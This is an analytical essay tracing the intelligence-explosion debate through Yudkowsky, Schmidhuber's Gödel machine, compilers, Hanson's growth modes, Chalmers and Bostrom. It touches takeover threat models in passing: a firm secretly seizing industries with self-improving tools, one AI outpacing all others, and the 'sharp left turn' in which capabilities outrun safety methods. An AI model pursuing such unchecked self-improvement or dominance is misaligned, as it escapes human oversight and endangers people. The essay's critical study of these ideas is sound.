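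The memory example also shows why he thought rewriting code was different from buying faster chips. A faster chip only runs the existing memory method faster. If the AI invents a better method, it can install that method and use it in all its later work, including inventing more methods.

Yudkowsky set this out in 2008 by dividing a mind's work into five levels. When a person writes a chess program, the program is the object level. The levels below it are, in order, what the person knows about chess, what they know about solving problems in general, the brain's own algorithms, and the process that produced those algorithms, which for humans was natural selection. People can improve every level above the brain's algorithms, but the algorithms themselves stay almost fixed. For an AI that writes its own algorithms, the top and bottom levels become the same. By this time Yudkowsky had changed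 his mind about his 1996 hardware loop, and the question of what happens when computers do the research on computing power now sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him.

The programmer Hal Finney doubted that the memory example was so simple. A new method might store things better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly, and someone has to decide whether that is an improvement. He added that there were not many standard algorithms that he, as a professional, would expect to improve significantly. Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed AI would value every part of itself by how much it contributed to the AI's goals, which would settle the trade-offs. That answers the first doubt but not the second, because knowing what "better" means doesn't guarantee that a better method exists or is easy to find. The example also assumes an AI made of separate parts with known purposes. This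 doesn't describe a modern neural network well, and changing such a network's design usually means training it again.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

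1. It starts with an initial program in two parts. One part acts on the world and collects rewards, and the other searches for proofs. Both sit in memory that the machine can overwrite.
2. It has a list of axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own initial program, what it may assume about its environment, and the rules of logic and arithmetic needed to reason about these.
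3. It has a utility function, which gives the value of any situation. Usually this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.
4. The proof searcher generates proofs systematically, looking for a theorem that a particular rewrite, if made now, would give higher expected utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
5. When it finds such a theorem, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can change any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The new program then continues from there.

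The fourth step compares each rewrite with continuing the search, including everything the machine might find later. Suppose the machine's expected future reward is 1,000 units if it never changes, and 1,080 if it installs a new planning routine, after subtracting any reward lost by installing it. If continuing the search is worth 1,090, because a better rewrite is likely to turn up soon, then the theorem about the planning routine is false and the machine keeps searching.

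Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are sound, any rewrite the machine makes is better, by its own utility function, than waiting for another one. This rules out the common problem of a small improvement now blocking a larger one later. The standard is also much higher than EURISKO's, which required only that a heuristic score well.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that a Gödel machine will ever rewrite itself, because the machine could search forever without finding a useful proof. The theorem also does not establish how large any improvements will be or how quickly they will come, and an explosion depends on both.

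There are good reasons to expect something like that in practice. If each step of a proof allows ten choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of a hundred steps, and a proof about how a change to a large program affects its whole future would need far more steps. Trying the simplest methods of proof first helps, but not nearly enough. The axioms would also have to describe the environment well enough to prove things about future rewards, and nobody knows how to write such axioms for the real world.

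Even with unlimited time, the machine would miss some good rewrites. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements about which rewrites would help. His second theorem shows that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency, which makes it hard for the machine to prove that a successor using the same axioms will reach only true conclusions.

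The more ordinary difficulty is that programmers usually improve software by trying a method that seems promising and keeping it if it works. Requiring a proof first would rule out most of these changes, so a 2025 system called the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. This brings back EURISKO's problem of changes that score well without being any good. Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that Schmidhuber's design contained a genuine loop from a program's output back to its own algorithms, but he thought the problem was somewhat harder than Schmidhuber supposed.

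### The compiler that compiles itself

Some programs have rewritten themselves successfully for decades. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes the program faster or smaller without changing what it computes. Compilers are programs too, and many can compile themselves.

Suppose an old, simple compiler translates the source text of a new optimising one. The result, version 1, produces fast code but is itself slow. Version 1 then compiles the same source text to produce version 2, which runs perhaps 50% faster. Self-improvement ends after this one round. If version 2 compiles the text again, version 3 is identical to version 2, because versions 1 and 2 apply the same optimisations and differ only in speed. The standard way of building GCC, a widely used compiler, therefore includes a check that two successive versions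 match.

Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Recursion, Magic* that the compiler's improvements to itself do not improve its ability to improve itself. This is a useful correction to the idea that software is special, because the compiler gets more from the same hardware without outside help and still stops improving almost at once.

Yudkowsky noticed an exception, which arises when the compiler has far more possible optimisations to try than it has time for, so a faster version gets through more of them. If the first round makes it 20% faster, the next round can do 20% more work and finds 20% more savings, for a total gain of 24%. The round after that brings the total to 24.8%, and with further rounds it approaches a limit of 25%.

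| First gain in speed | Final gain if savings stay proportional to work |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |
| 100% | no limit |

By this rule, speed increases without limit only if the first round at least doubles it. Yudkowsky called the rule unrealistic, and the later gains it predicts are far too large, since a real compiler finds the big speedups early and the remaining ones are smaller and harder to find.

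### Insight, and why a mind might not stop

If EURISKO and the compiler both eventually stop improving themselves, a mind that keeps improving must differ from them in some way. Yudkowsky gave his account of the difference in a series of posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected these posts with Robin Hanson's replies. The "foom" in the title is the sound of something suddenly catching fire.

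In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a chain reaction, using figures from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, about one part in 800 lower, it would have died out. Yudkowsky thought self-improving programs might divide just as sharply between those that stall and those that keep improving, though their progress would be less smooth, since a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

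Yudkowsky thought EURISKO fell short because it lacked insight, his term for knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example is Newton's calculus, which removes the need for a separate trick for each curve. EURISKO mostly tried small changes near the heuristics it already had, guided by a few rules. A mind that understood *why* certain heuristics work could skip most of this trial and error, and if it understood the theory of AI, it could apply that theory to its own design. He therefore expected a jump once AI systems could do AI theory.

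He also argued from feedback. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year yields $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, but grows to about $1,745 if the owner reinvests it. In his view, an AI that rewrites its own algorithms can reinvest at a level where humans never could. Each level of the mind feeds the next, so small differences compound through the whole chain, and he concluded that "it should either flatline or blow up". Steady progress at a human pace would need exactly the right amount of diminishing returns, which he saw as a very narrow target. He admitted, though, that equations like the bond's could not really describe a self-improving AI.

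Critics replied that he had assumed, without proving it, that insight would keep a self-improving program from stalling. One reader of the *Recursion, Magic* post asked what evidence there was that insight applies to creating intelligence at all. Another wrote that all insights "eventually bottom out in the same way that Eurisko bottomed out". EURISKO's history can't settle the dispute, because we would expect the program to stall whether it lacked the necessary insight or all such programs eventually stall.

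Yudkowsky's own example makes the difficulty worse. He conceded that insights don't quite repeat, and that nobody can reuse the method by which Newton found calculus to get one twice as powerful, then three times as powerful. A loop of self-improvement needs something close to that repetition, with a steady supply of insights about AI, each making the next easier to find.

Human researchers have insight, and by 2008 they had spent about fifty years applying it to AI. Yudkowsky judged that when they pushed on their designs for general AI, "mainly nothing" happened. So human-level insight is not enough to start the loop. A defender could answer that these researchers had no working general AI to improve, and that improving a mind whose code you can read should be easier than inventing the first one. That is plausible, but it is a different argument, and it doesn't establish how much insight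 is enough. One reader asked whether the threshold was the intelligence of a single AI researcher or of all of them together, the same gap that appeared in Good's third step.

Another critic, Phil Goetz, disputed the idea of a narrow target. He argued that anyone who keeps studying the same subject gets ever smaller returns, so constant progress takes exponentially more resources, and that an AI studying its own improvement would have the same problem. Yudkowsky thought the history of evolution and technology nearly ruled out returns diminishing that fast, and asked for some other reason that self-improvement would slow. Goetz wanted equations with specific numbers.

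A simple equation shows that an AI's growth can avoid both levelling off and exploding under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggested. Suppose an AI's rate of progress is proportional to the square root of its ability. If its ability starts at 1 and at first improves at a rate of 1 a year, it reaches 36 after ten years and about 2,600 after a hundred. Its ability never levels off, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year to about 17% after ten years and 2% after a hundred. Any power between 0 and 1 gives the same general pattern. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's point still holds, because the unit of time could be a day instead of a year. Ability would then grow 2,600-fold in about three months, which would look like an explosion to anyone watching, even though its growth rate was falling.

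In a comment to Hanson under *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky granted that most AIs won't take off, and that a self-improving loop can stay stuck "for a billion years" if its output is flat or limited. This makes the theory hard to test on failures, because any program that stops improving counts as one that wasn't good enough. Hanson objected that many earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, so the dispute was about how closely those innovations resembled an AI rewriting itself.

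## 2008: the comparisons with the origin of life and the rise of humans

By 2008 nobody had seen an AI system rewrite itself into something far more capable, so Yudkowsky argued from two past events, the origin of life and the rise of humans. In his account, each introduced a new way of finding good designs and changed the pace of what followed. Hanson used a longer list that included farming and industry, and drew a different lesson.

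### From chance to natural selection

Yudkowsky's essay *The First World Takeover*, reprinted in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, starts with the Big Bang and the nine billion uneventful years after it. Stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned unusually long passed nothing on to the next one. Anything complicated had to arise from scratch by chance.

This changed with the first replicator, a molecule (or a ring of molecules that helped each other form) that made copies of itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of these errors made the copies better at replicating. Those copies became common and then produced errors of their own. From then on, the search for designs could start from the best designs so far.

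Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of copying with invented numbers. If the chance of coming across a particular self-copying molecule was 10⁻³⁰, and it then made ten billion copies, the chance would rise to 10⁻²⁰. That is a huge increase, but only in the amount of one molecule. He thought copying errors mattered far more, because they led to molecules that chance alone would never have produced.

He also argued that the amount of material mattered little. A single mountain on the early Earth weighed far more than all the replicators. If someone had replaced the first few tons of replicators with a few dozen modern cells, life would have advanced by billions of years, and the cells would soon have replaced the lost mass. On this account, the origin of life was an algorithmic gain. But a modern cell contains designs that took billions of years to find, so the swap shows the value of accumulated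 designs rather than the quality of the search method. The human case has the same difficulty, since humans have both brains and accumulated knowledge.

### From natural selection to human design

Population genetics gives a rough idea of how slow natural selection is. A gene that increases its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 1% advantage and a population of 10,000, that is about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Organs with many interdependent parts are harder to evolve. If an organ needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one individual in a thousand has all ten. So selection mostly builds complicated organs by adding one useful part at a time, whereas an engineer can design ten parts at once, even if each would be useless without the others.

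For most of their history, brains contributed little to the accumulation of complex designs. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2008, gives two reasons. What a cat learns over its life is lost when it dies, and animal skills are narrow, so a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Humans can make almost anything and pass on their skills through language and writing, so their designs accumulate. Yudkowsky writes that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts "in a single afternoon".

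His *Surprised by Brains* (2008) presents the comparison as a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligent being and are arguing about early humans. The believer expects brains to beat natural selection by about "three orders of magnitude", or a thousand times. The sceptic objects that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that chimpanzees, with 95% of the same genes, should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Both objections are sensible but turned out to be wrong. Even the believer is far too cautious, since his boldest forecast is that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

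A reader asked how this differed from the surface analogies that Yudkowsky criticised in others. He replied that it was a surface analogy, and that "if it proved anything, the debate would have just ended". He meant it only to show that a correct forecast would have sounded absurd at the time. That is a fair answer to people who reject an intelligence explosion because it sounds absurd, but many forecasts that sound absurd are wrong.

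The comparison is better evidence for new abilities. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes how humans would look to someone used to evolutionary time, who would not expect them to fly across continents for at least another ten million years. Humans left footprints on the Moon within that time. Natural selection probably could not have done this even with more time, because every step towards a Moon landing would have had to help some animal reproduce.

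Yudkowsky expected AI to be a sharper break with the past than the origin of life or the rise of humans, because an AI could rewrite its own algorithms. In both earlier cases, the search process stayed almost fixed. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection. A few developments, such as DNA and sex, did change how natural selection worked, and biologists divide the history of life by them. The human brain's algorithms have also stayed the same.

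The origin of life and the rise of humans are therefore weak evidence for the self-contained loop, because the loop was mostly missing in both cases. They can show that a better searcher gets further than a worse one, but not how far a searcher gets by improving itself.

### How much faster?

The two comparisons could be combined into the claim that life changed the Earth faster than geology had, and humans changed it thousands of times faster than evolution had.

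Life certainly changed the Earth in ways that geology alone would not have, but it is hard to confirm that it worked faster than geological processes. The oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. So life took around a billion years to have its greatest effect on the atmosphere, while the Atlantic Ocean has opened in less than 200 million years.

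The "thousands" depend on what one compares. If a useful way of making tools spreads through a population of 10,000 in two generations, or 50 years, it spreads about 900 times as fast as the gene in the earlier example. This agrees with the believer's three orders of magnitude, but it measures how fast ideas spread, not how fast people have them. Comparing the programmer's afternoon with a million years gives a much bigger ratio, about two billion if the afternoon is four hours long. But the programmer relies on languages, chips and mathematics that other people took decades or centuries to develop.

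Whole populations give a steadier measure. Hanson estimated world economic output over the last two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). For most of that time he had to infer output from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence and extra output meant extra people. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted the history well. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains since about 550 million years ago. The table rounds his figures and uses the 15-year doubling time he usually quotes for industry.

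| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above | Speed-up over animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Output of foragers | 230,000 years | about 150 times | about 150 times |
| Output under farming | 900 years | about 250 times | about 38,000 times |
| Output under industry | 15 years | 60 times | about 2.3 million times |

By this measure foragers, who account for nearly all of human history, fall well short of "thousands", and farmers far exceed it. The ratios are smaller if the baseline is the growth of human ancestors' brains, which was much faster than Hanson's average for animals. Those brains roughly tripled in size in three million years, or doubled every 1.9 million years. Foragers' output grew only about 8 times as fast as that, farmers' about 2,000 times and industry's over 100,000 times. All these ratios are imprecise,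 partly because they compare brain size with economic output. With either baseline, however, most of the speed-up came with farming and industry, long after humans had evolved.

### Hanson's next mode

If growth has jumped to a faster mode several times, it might do so again. In a short message from June 1998 titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson roughly forecast that within about fifty years the economy might move to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. The revised paper gives a shorter and narrower range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

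Much of this precision comes from Hanson's choice of formula. The simplest formula adds the modes together, but it makes the shift from farming to industry more abrupt than it really was. To fit the data, he had to add another mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. This mode splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. If the next jump could be as small as those, the next doubling time could be as long as four years.

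He preferred a formula that allows gradual transitions. If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode, the total is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A large a means a sudden switch from one mode to the other, and an a near zero means a very slow one. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land, and a = 0.094 for industry, which farmers could use as well. In this fit, the industrial revolution is only half finished in 2020, and its eventual doubling time is 6.3 years. The past jumps are all between 150-fold and 250-fold, and dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives Hanson's one to two weeks.

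This formula has an average error of 1.7%, and the simple sum has one of 1.8%, so the data hardly favour either, even though their forecasts range from nine days to four years. More recent growth counts against the version he preferred, which implies that the world economy should have been doubling about every 13 years early this century. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder that has studied long-run growth, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

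Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), written for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, gives rounder doubling times of a quarter of a million years for foragers and 900 years for farmers. Econlib (2008) quotes the article's extrapolation that growth would speed up 60-fold to 250-fold, and that an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's range roughly fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks.

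The early data are also thin. For the period before 10,000 BC, the paper relies on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. One modeller of long-run growth, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, wrote that the data are "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than a verbal debate. *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt its author knows of to work out whether a faster mode could come next. It also quotes Hanson's conditions, which are that one accepts that growth comes in separate modes and that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones.

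In Open Philanthropy's account, the economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown larger, so the whole of history might lie on one accelerating curve, without separate modes. Hanson tested a simple curve of this kind, but it fitted much worse than separate modes, with an average error of 10%, and it implied infinite output in 2004. More flexible versions can avoid that. The choice between one curve and separate modes matters for Yudkowsky's argument because, on a single curve, growth itself causes the speed-up and no new kind of thinker is needed.

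### The debate of late 2008

When Hanson suggested in conversation that Yudkowsky check his theory against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers. He thought extrapolating a trend works only while its causes stay the same. Moore's law, for example, depended on engineers whose brains all ran at the same speed, so it is a poor guide to chip design by minds a million times faster. In such cases, he argued, one has to reason about the causes themselves and can expect only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here".

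Hanson put the chance that his series would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact. His forecast was, if anything, the more dramatic of the two in its numbers, since he predicted an economy that doubles every few weeks.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about where the growth would happen. Hanson thought it less than 1% likely that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10%. Hanson expected a whole economy of machines and firms to speed up together. *When Is "Soon"?*, a later post on his blog, describes such a future, in which the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000, but gradually, with shorter gaps between generations. Change would be about 330 times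 as fast as in the past, and there would be no single winner.

To make his case, Hanson described an imaginary company that secretly uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help to improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have saved the team. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come gradually from the many people who build and use them.

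Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were the wrong kind of example, and was taken aback that Hanson could treat a computer mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. Some arithmetic supports him. If better tools speed up just a tenth of a researcher's work, then even infinitely fast tools raise output by only 11%. A better way of thinking could improve much more of the work. But this doesn't answer the point about small insights. If intelligence depends on thousands of separate tricks, then a small project that rewrites its own AI has to find thousands of them, just as a toolmaker does.

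Hanson also asked how quickly innovations spread to others. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other, and early humans could not have passed a better brain to chimpanzees, because genes rarely cross between species. Farming and industry spread much more widely because people could imitate their neighbours. He concluded that the gap between winners and losers had narrowed as information became easier to copy, and asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from soon reaching the others. Yudkowsky answered that a human can't simply install a better cortical algorithm.

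That answer covers humans but not other AI systems. Software is much easier to copy than a brain, so if their owners allowed it, AI systems with similar designs could share an improvement more easily than any two people can. The comparison with early humans therefore supports Yudkowsky on whether people could keep up with AI, but it supports Hanson much better on whether one AI would leave all the others behind.

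Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which past events were fair comparisons. Hanson counted animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that farming "sets too low a standard" and wanted to include only cases where the process of searching for designs had itself changed. Yet in Hanson's figures, growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with the switch to farming and about 150 with the arrival of human foragers. That is odd if a new kind of mind matters so much more than a new way of living.

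### Better brains, bigger brains or better teachers

The comparison with humans is evidence about better algorithms only if humans got ahead because of better algorithms. They could also have got ahead because of more hardware (bigger brains) or a better way of keeping what they learned.

The best evidence for the hardware explanation comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. She and her colleagues developed a way to count a brain's cells by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension and counting the nuclei in samples. In a 2009 paper she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. She concluded that it is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. On this evidence, it has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's brain but follows the same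 primate pattern. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh more than 30 kilograms, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons.

A threefold gain in hardware is small in computing, where it takes about three years under Moore's law. If a gain of that size explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans, then extra hardware can do more than finish the same work sooner, and speed gains are harder to separate from new abilities than the example of the fast dog suggested. But neuron counts don't show what the neurons compute. Two machines with the same number of transistors can run very different programs, so better algorithms could also be part of the explanation.

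In *New report*, which outlines his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky writes that most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an ancestor or near relative with a brain about a third the size of ours, was "probably improved software". He expected better algorithms and larger brains to evolve together. Brains use a lot of energy, so they evolve to be larger only when the extra tissue is useful enough to justify the energy it uses. Better algorithms would make each additional neuron more useful, and selection would then favour more neurons. This account is hard to test because fossils preserve the size of the brain but not its algorithms.

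He had already used the same history in 2008 to answer the objection that each improvement in intelligence might take exponentially more effort than the last. He argued that selection had acted on human ancestors with roughly constant strength, and that equal gains had not taken longer and longer to arrive. This is some evidence against steeply rising difficulty, at least between an ape's intelligence and a human's. But the constant strength of selection is a guess, since growing social competition could have increased it. Brains also stopped getting much bigger hundreds of thousands of years ago, and Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours.

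The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the strongest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans succeed because they learn so well from one another, and would do badly on their own wits alone. He describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who wasted away in 1861 in a part of central Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate the same fern as the locals but did not know how to prepare it safely. He also cites 2007 experiments by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from a demonstration.

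If Henrich is right, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a difference in what they learn from earlier generations. Human brains must still differ in some way that makes this learning possible, because teaching chimpanzees has not enabled them to develop a civilisation. But even a modest change in the brain could have large effects.

History since the first farms supports the importance of culture, because people have had nearly the same brains throughout. The historian Ian Morris has built an index of social development that measures how much societies can get done. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the score had risen by about 900 points since the ice age, to between 900 and 1,000 today. So nearly all of the measured progress happened without a better brain. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, a chapter of economic history, attributes the move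 to settled life and then farming to an outside cause, the swings in climate at the end of the last ice age. Innovation later continued without further such shocks.

This shows that enormous gains don't require rewriting the mind, which weakens the claim that better algorithms play a special role in an intelligence explosion. But it also suggests that a small change in a mind can lead to much larger gains, after a delay that nobody could have predicted from the brain alone.

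Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a different explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that chimpanzees were not selected for their ability to make technology or accumulate culture, so it is unsurprising that they were bad at both and that a fairly simple change made a great difference. Once those abilities began to increase fitness, selection could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, constantly try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find the simple changes early and usefulness to rise more smoothly. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

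A defender of the comparison can answer that smooth improvement in mental ability does not guarantee smooth effects. Slightly less capable humans came before modern ones, and they didn't prevent modern humans from pulling far ahead. Christiano's argument also applies only to abilities that developers aim at and can measure, not to abilities that arise as by-products of training for something else. The argument seems fairly strong for AI research, because developers have every reason to notice when their systems get better at it.

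Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that humans advanced so suddenly because culture began to preserve what each generation learned. People who predict a "sharp left turn", a moment when AI capabilities suddenly outrun the methods that keep AI safe, had used human evolution as a precedent. Pope describes evolution as two nested learning processes. Selection adjusts the genes a little in each generation. Within each lifetime, the brain does billions of times as much learning, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies. Once culture let each generation start from where the last one had stopped, progress would have sped up sharply even if brains had hardly improved.

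AI developers avoid this waste of learning by training systems on the written record of human culture from the start. AI has therefore already received the gain that humans had to wait for, and if that gain is what made humans special, AI can't get it a second time.

Pope's objection is the most damaging one to the comparison with humans, because it explains both why the jump happened and why it shouldn't happen again. But it doesn't account for the possibility that AI systems could, in principle, copy what one of them has learned directly into another. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, through speech and writing. How much copying would add depends on how much knowledge AI systems would otherwise lose, which we can't estimate from human history.

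### What two precedents can support

Both precedents show that the future pace of change need not resemble the past. Before the first replicator, an observer who had studied only stars and rocks would have had no reason to expect anything like a squirrel. Hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution before humans would have given the same observer reason to think that brains hardly matter. The lack of a precedent is therefore not a reliable reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, because the same reasoning would have been wrong at least twice before.

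It is much harder to claim that the next new kind of searcher will have the same effect. Yudkowsky picked the replicator and humans because they changed the world, and a fair sample would include searchers that didn't, such as the immune system. Inside an infected animal, cells that make antibodies mutate and compete, and within weeks they produce better antibodies than the animal was born with. This is very fast natural selection, but it did not transform the pace of life on Earth because the animal's offspring do not inherit the results. Cats' brains did not transform it either, for the same reason. The replicator and humans both had a way of keeping each gain and building on it. Software has that too, which is a better reason to take the comparison seriously than cleverness alone.

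The comparisons are also subject to a selection effect. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a hypothetical case in which life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it appeared, before anyone could wonder about its origins. People on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of progress. Any species that can discuss these two transitions must have come through both, however unlikely they were, so they provide little evidence of how often such transitions succeed.

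Estimates of past speed-ups, which might suggest the size of the next one, include factors of 60, 150, 250, a thousand and two billion, depending on who is counting and what they count. Yudkowsky himself wrote that such analogies are "at best good for qualitative predictions", and that he was choosing among them with the help of other beliefs about how minds work, so his argument has to depend mostly on those beliefs.

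## 2010 to 2014: faster thinking and better thinking told apart

Before 2010, most discussion of an intelligence explosion took place on mailing lists and blogs. The philosopher David Chalmers thought academics were wrong to ignore the argument for one, and he restated it as premises and a conclusion so that anyone who disagreed would have to say which step they rejected. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also separated two explosions that earlier writers had often treated as one. In a speed explosion, faster machines design still faster machines, as in the hardware loops of Solomonoff and the young Yudkowsky. In an intelligence explosion, more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Chalmers calls the two "logically independent", and he doesn't count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

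But he thought the two would work well together. In his example, each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first ten successors arrive within four calendar years, and the tenth is about a thousand times as fast as the original and 2.6 times as intelligent. If speed stayed the same, those ten generations would take twenty years. The tenth machine would arrive just as soon without the gains in intelligence, but it would be no more intelligent than the original.

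### The premise Good left out

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

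"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Any step can fail if something, such as a war, a ban or a lack of motivation, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers calls these obstacles defeaters and thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely.

He based the first premise partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. He argued that people, who have foresight, should manage it much sooner. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He saw software as the main obstacle and thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

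The second premise requires what he calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Machine learning probably qualifies, because a better learning algorithm should give a better system. Copying a human brain into a computer doesn't qualify, because once the copy is accurate, more accuracy won't make it more intelligent. Faster computers will then only make the copy run faster, until someone changes the design.

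The third premise needs the assumption that Good never stated, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, machines reach a hundred times human intelligence in 49 generations.

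Without the thesis, the gains may shrink with each generation, as they could in Good's argument. In Chalmers's own example, they are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and no machine ever gets more than about 21% above human level. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, and suspects that a 10% gain would lead to breakthroughs and an even bigger gain next time. His evidence is that a relatively small gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But Turing built on other people's mathematics, and the comparison covers only one gap in ability. Another gap of the same size could make less difference. Thorstad (2024), in a peer-reviewed critique,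 argues more generally that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough support for the growth in intelligence they assume.

Chalmers reduced how much he had to assume. The thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. He also restated the argument without general intelligence. It works for any ability that, as it increases, makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities then explode only if they increase along with programming ability, which Chalmers thought more likely for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

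If returns do diminish, he relies on speed instead, arguing that a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of the claim that better algorithms matter more than faster machines.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Vinge had distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people, in practice, can't.

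Grace compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. She points out that a mind running ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. She infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, and at least as well. If so, the first two forms differ mainly in efficiency, and only the third could supply new abilities.

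Bostrom's evidence for quality superintelligence includes comparisons between humans and other animals, and between humans themselves. People with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum simple tunes, although their minds otherwise work normally. Bostrom concludes that general intelligence isn't enough for some abilities, which depend on specialised circuits in the brain. Humans may all lack the circuits for other useful abilities, and might never notice. He speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it.

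This is better evidence than Vinge's fast dog because it is about human minds. Thinking faster probably wouldn't let someone with amusia recognise the tune by ear, but they could still identify it by measuring the pitch of each note and comparing the results with a songbook. Lacking the circuit makes the task slow and awkward but not impossible. The example also doesn't show that any of the abilities humans lack would help with designing AI.

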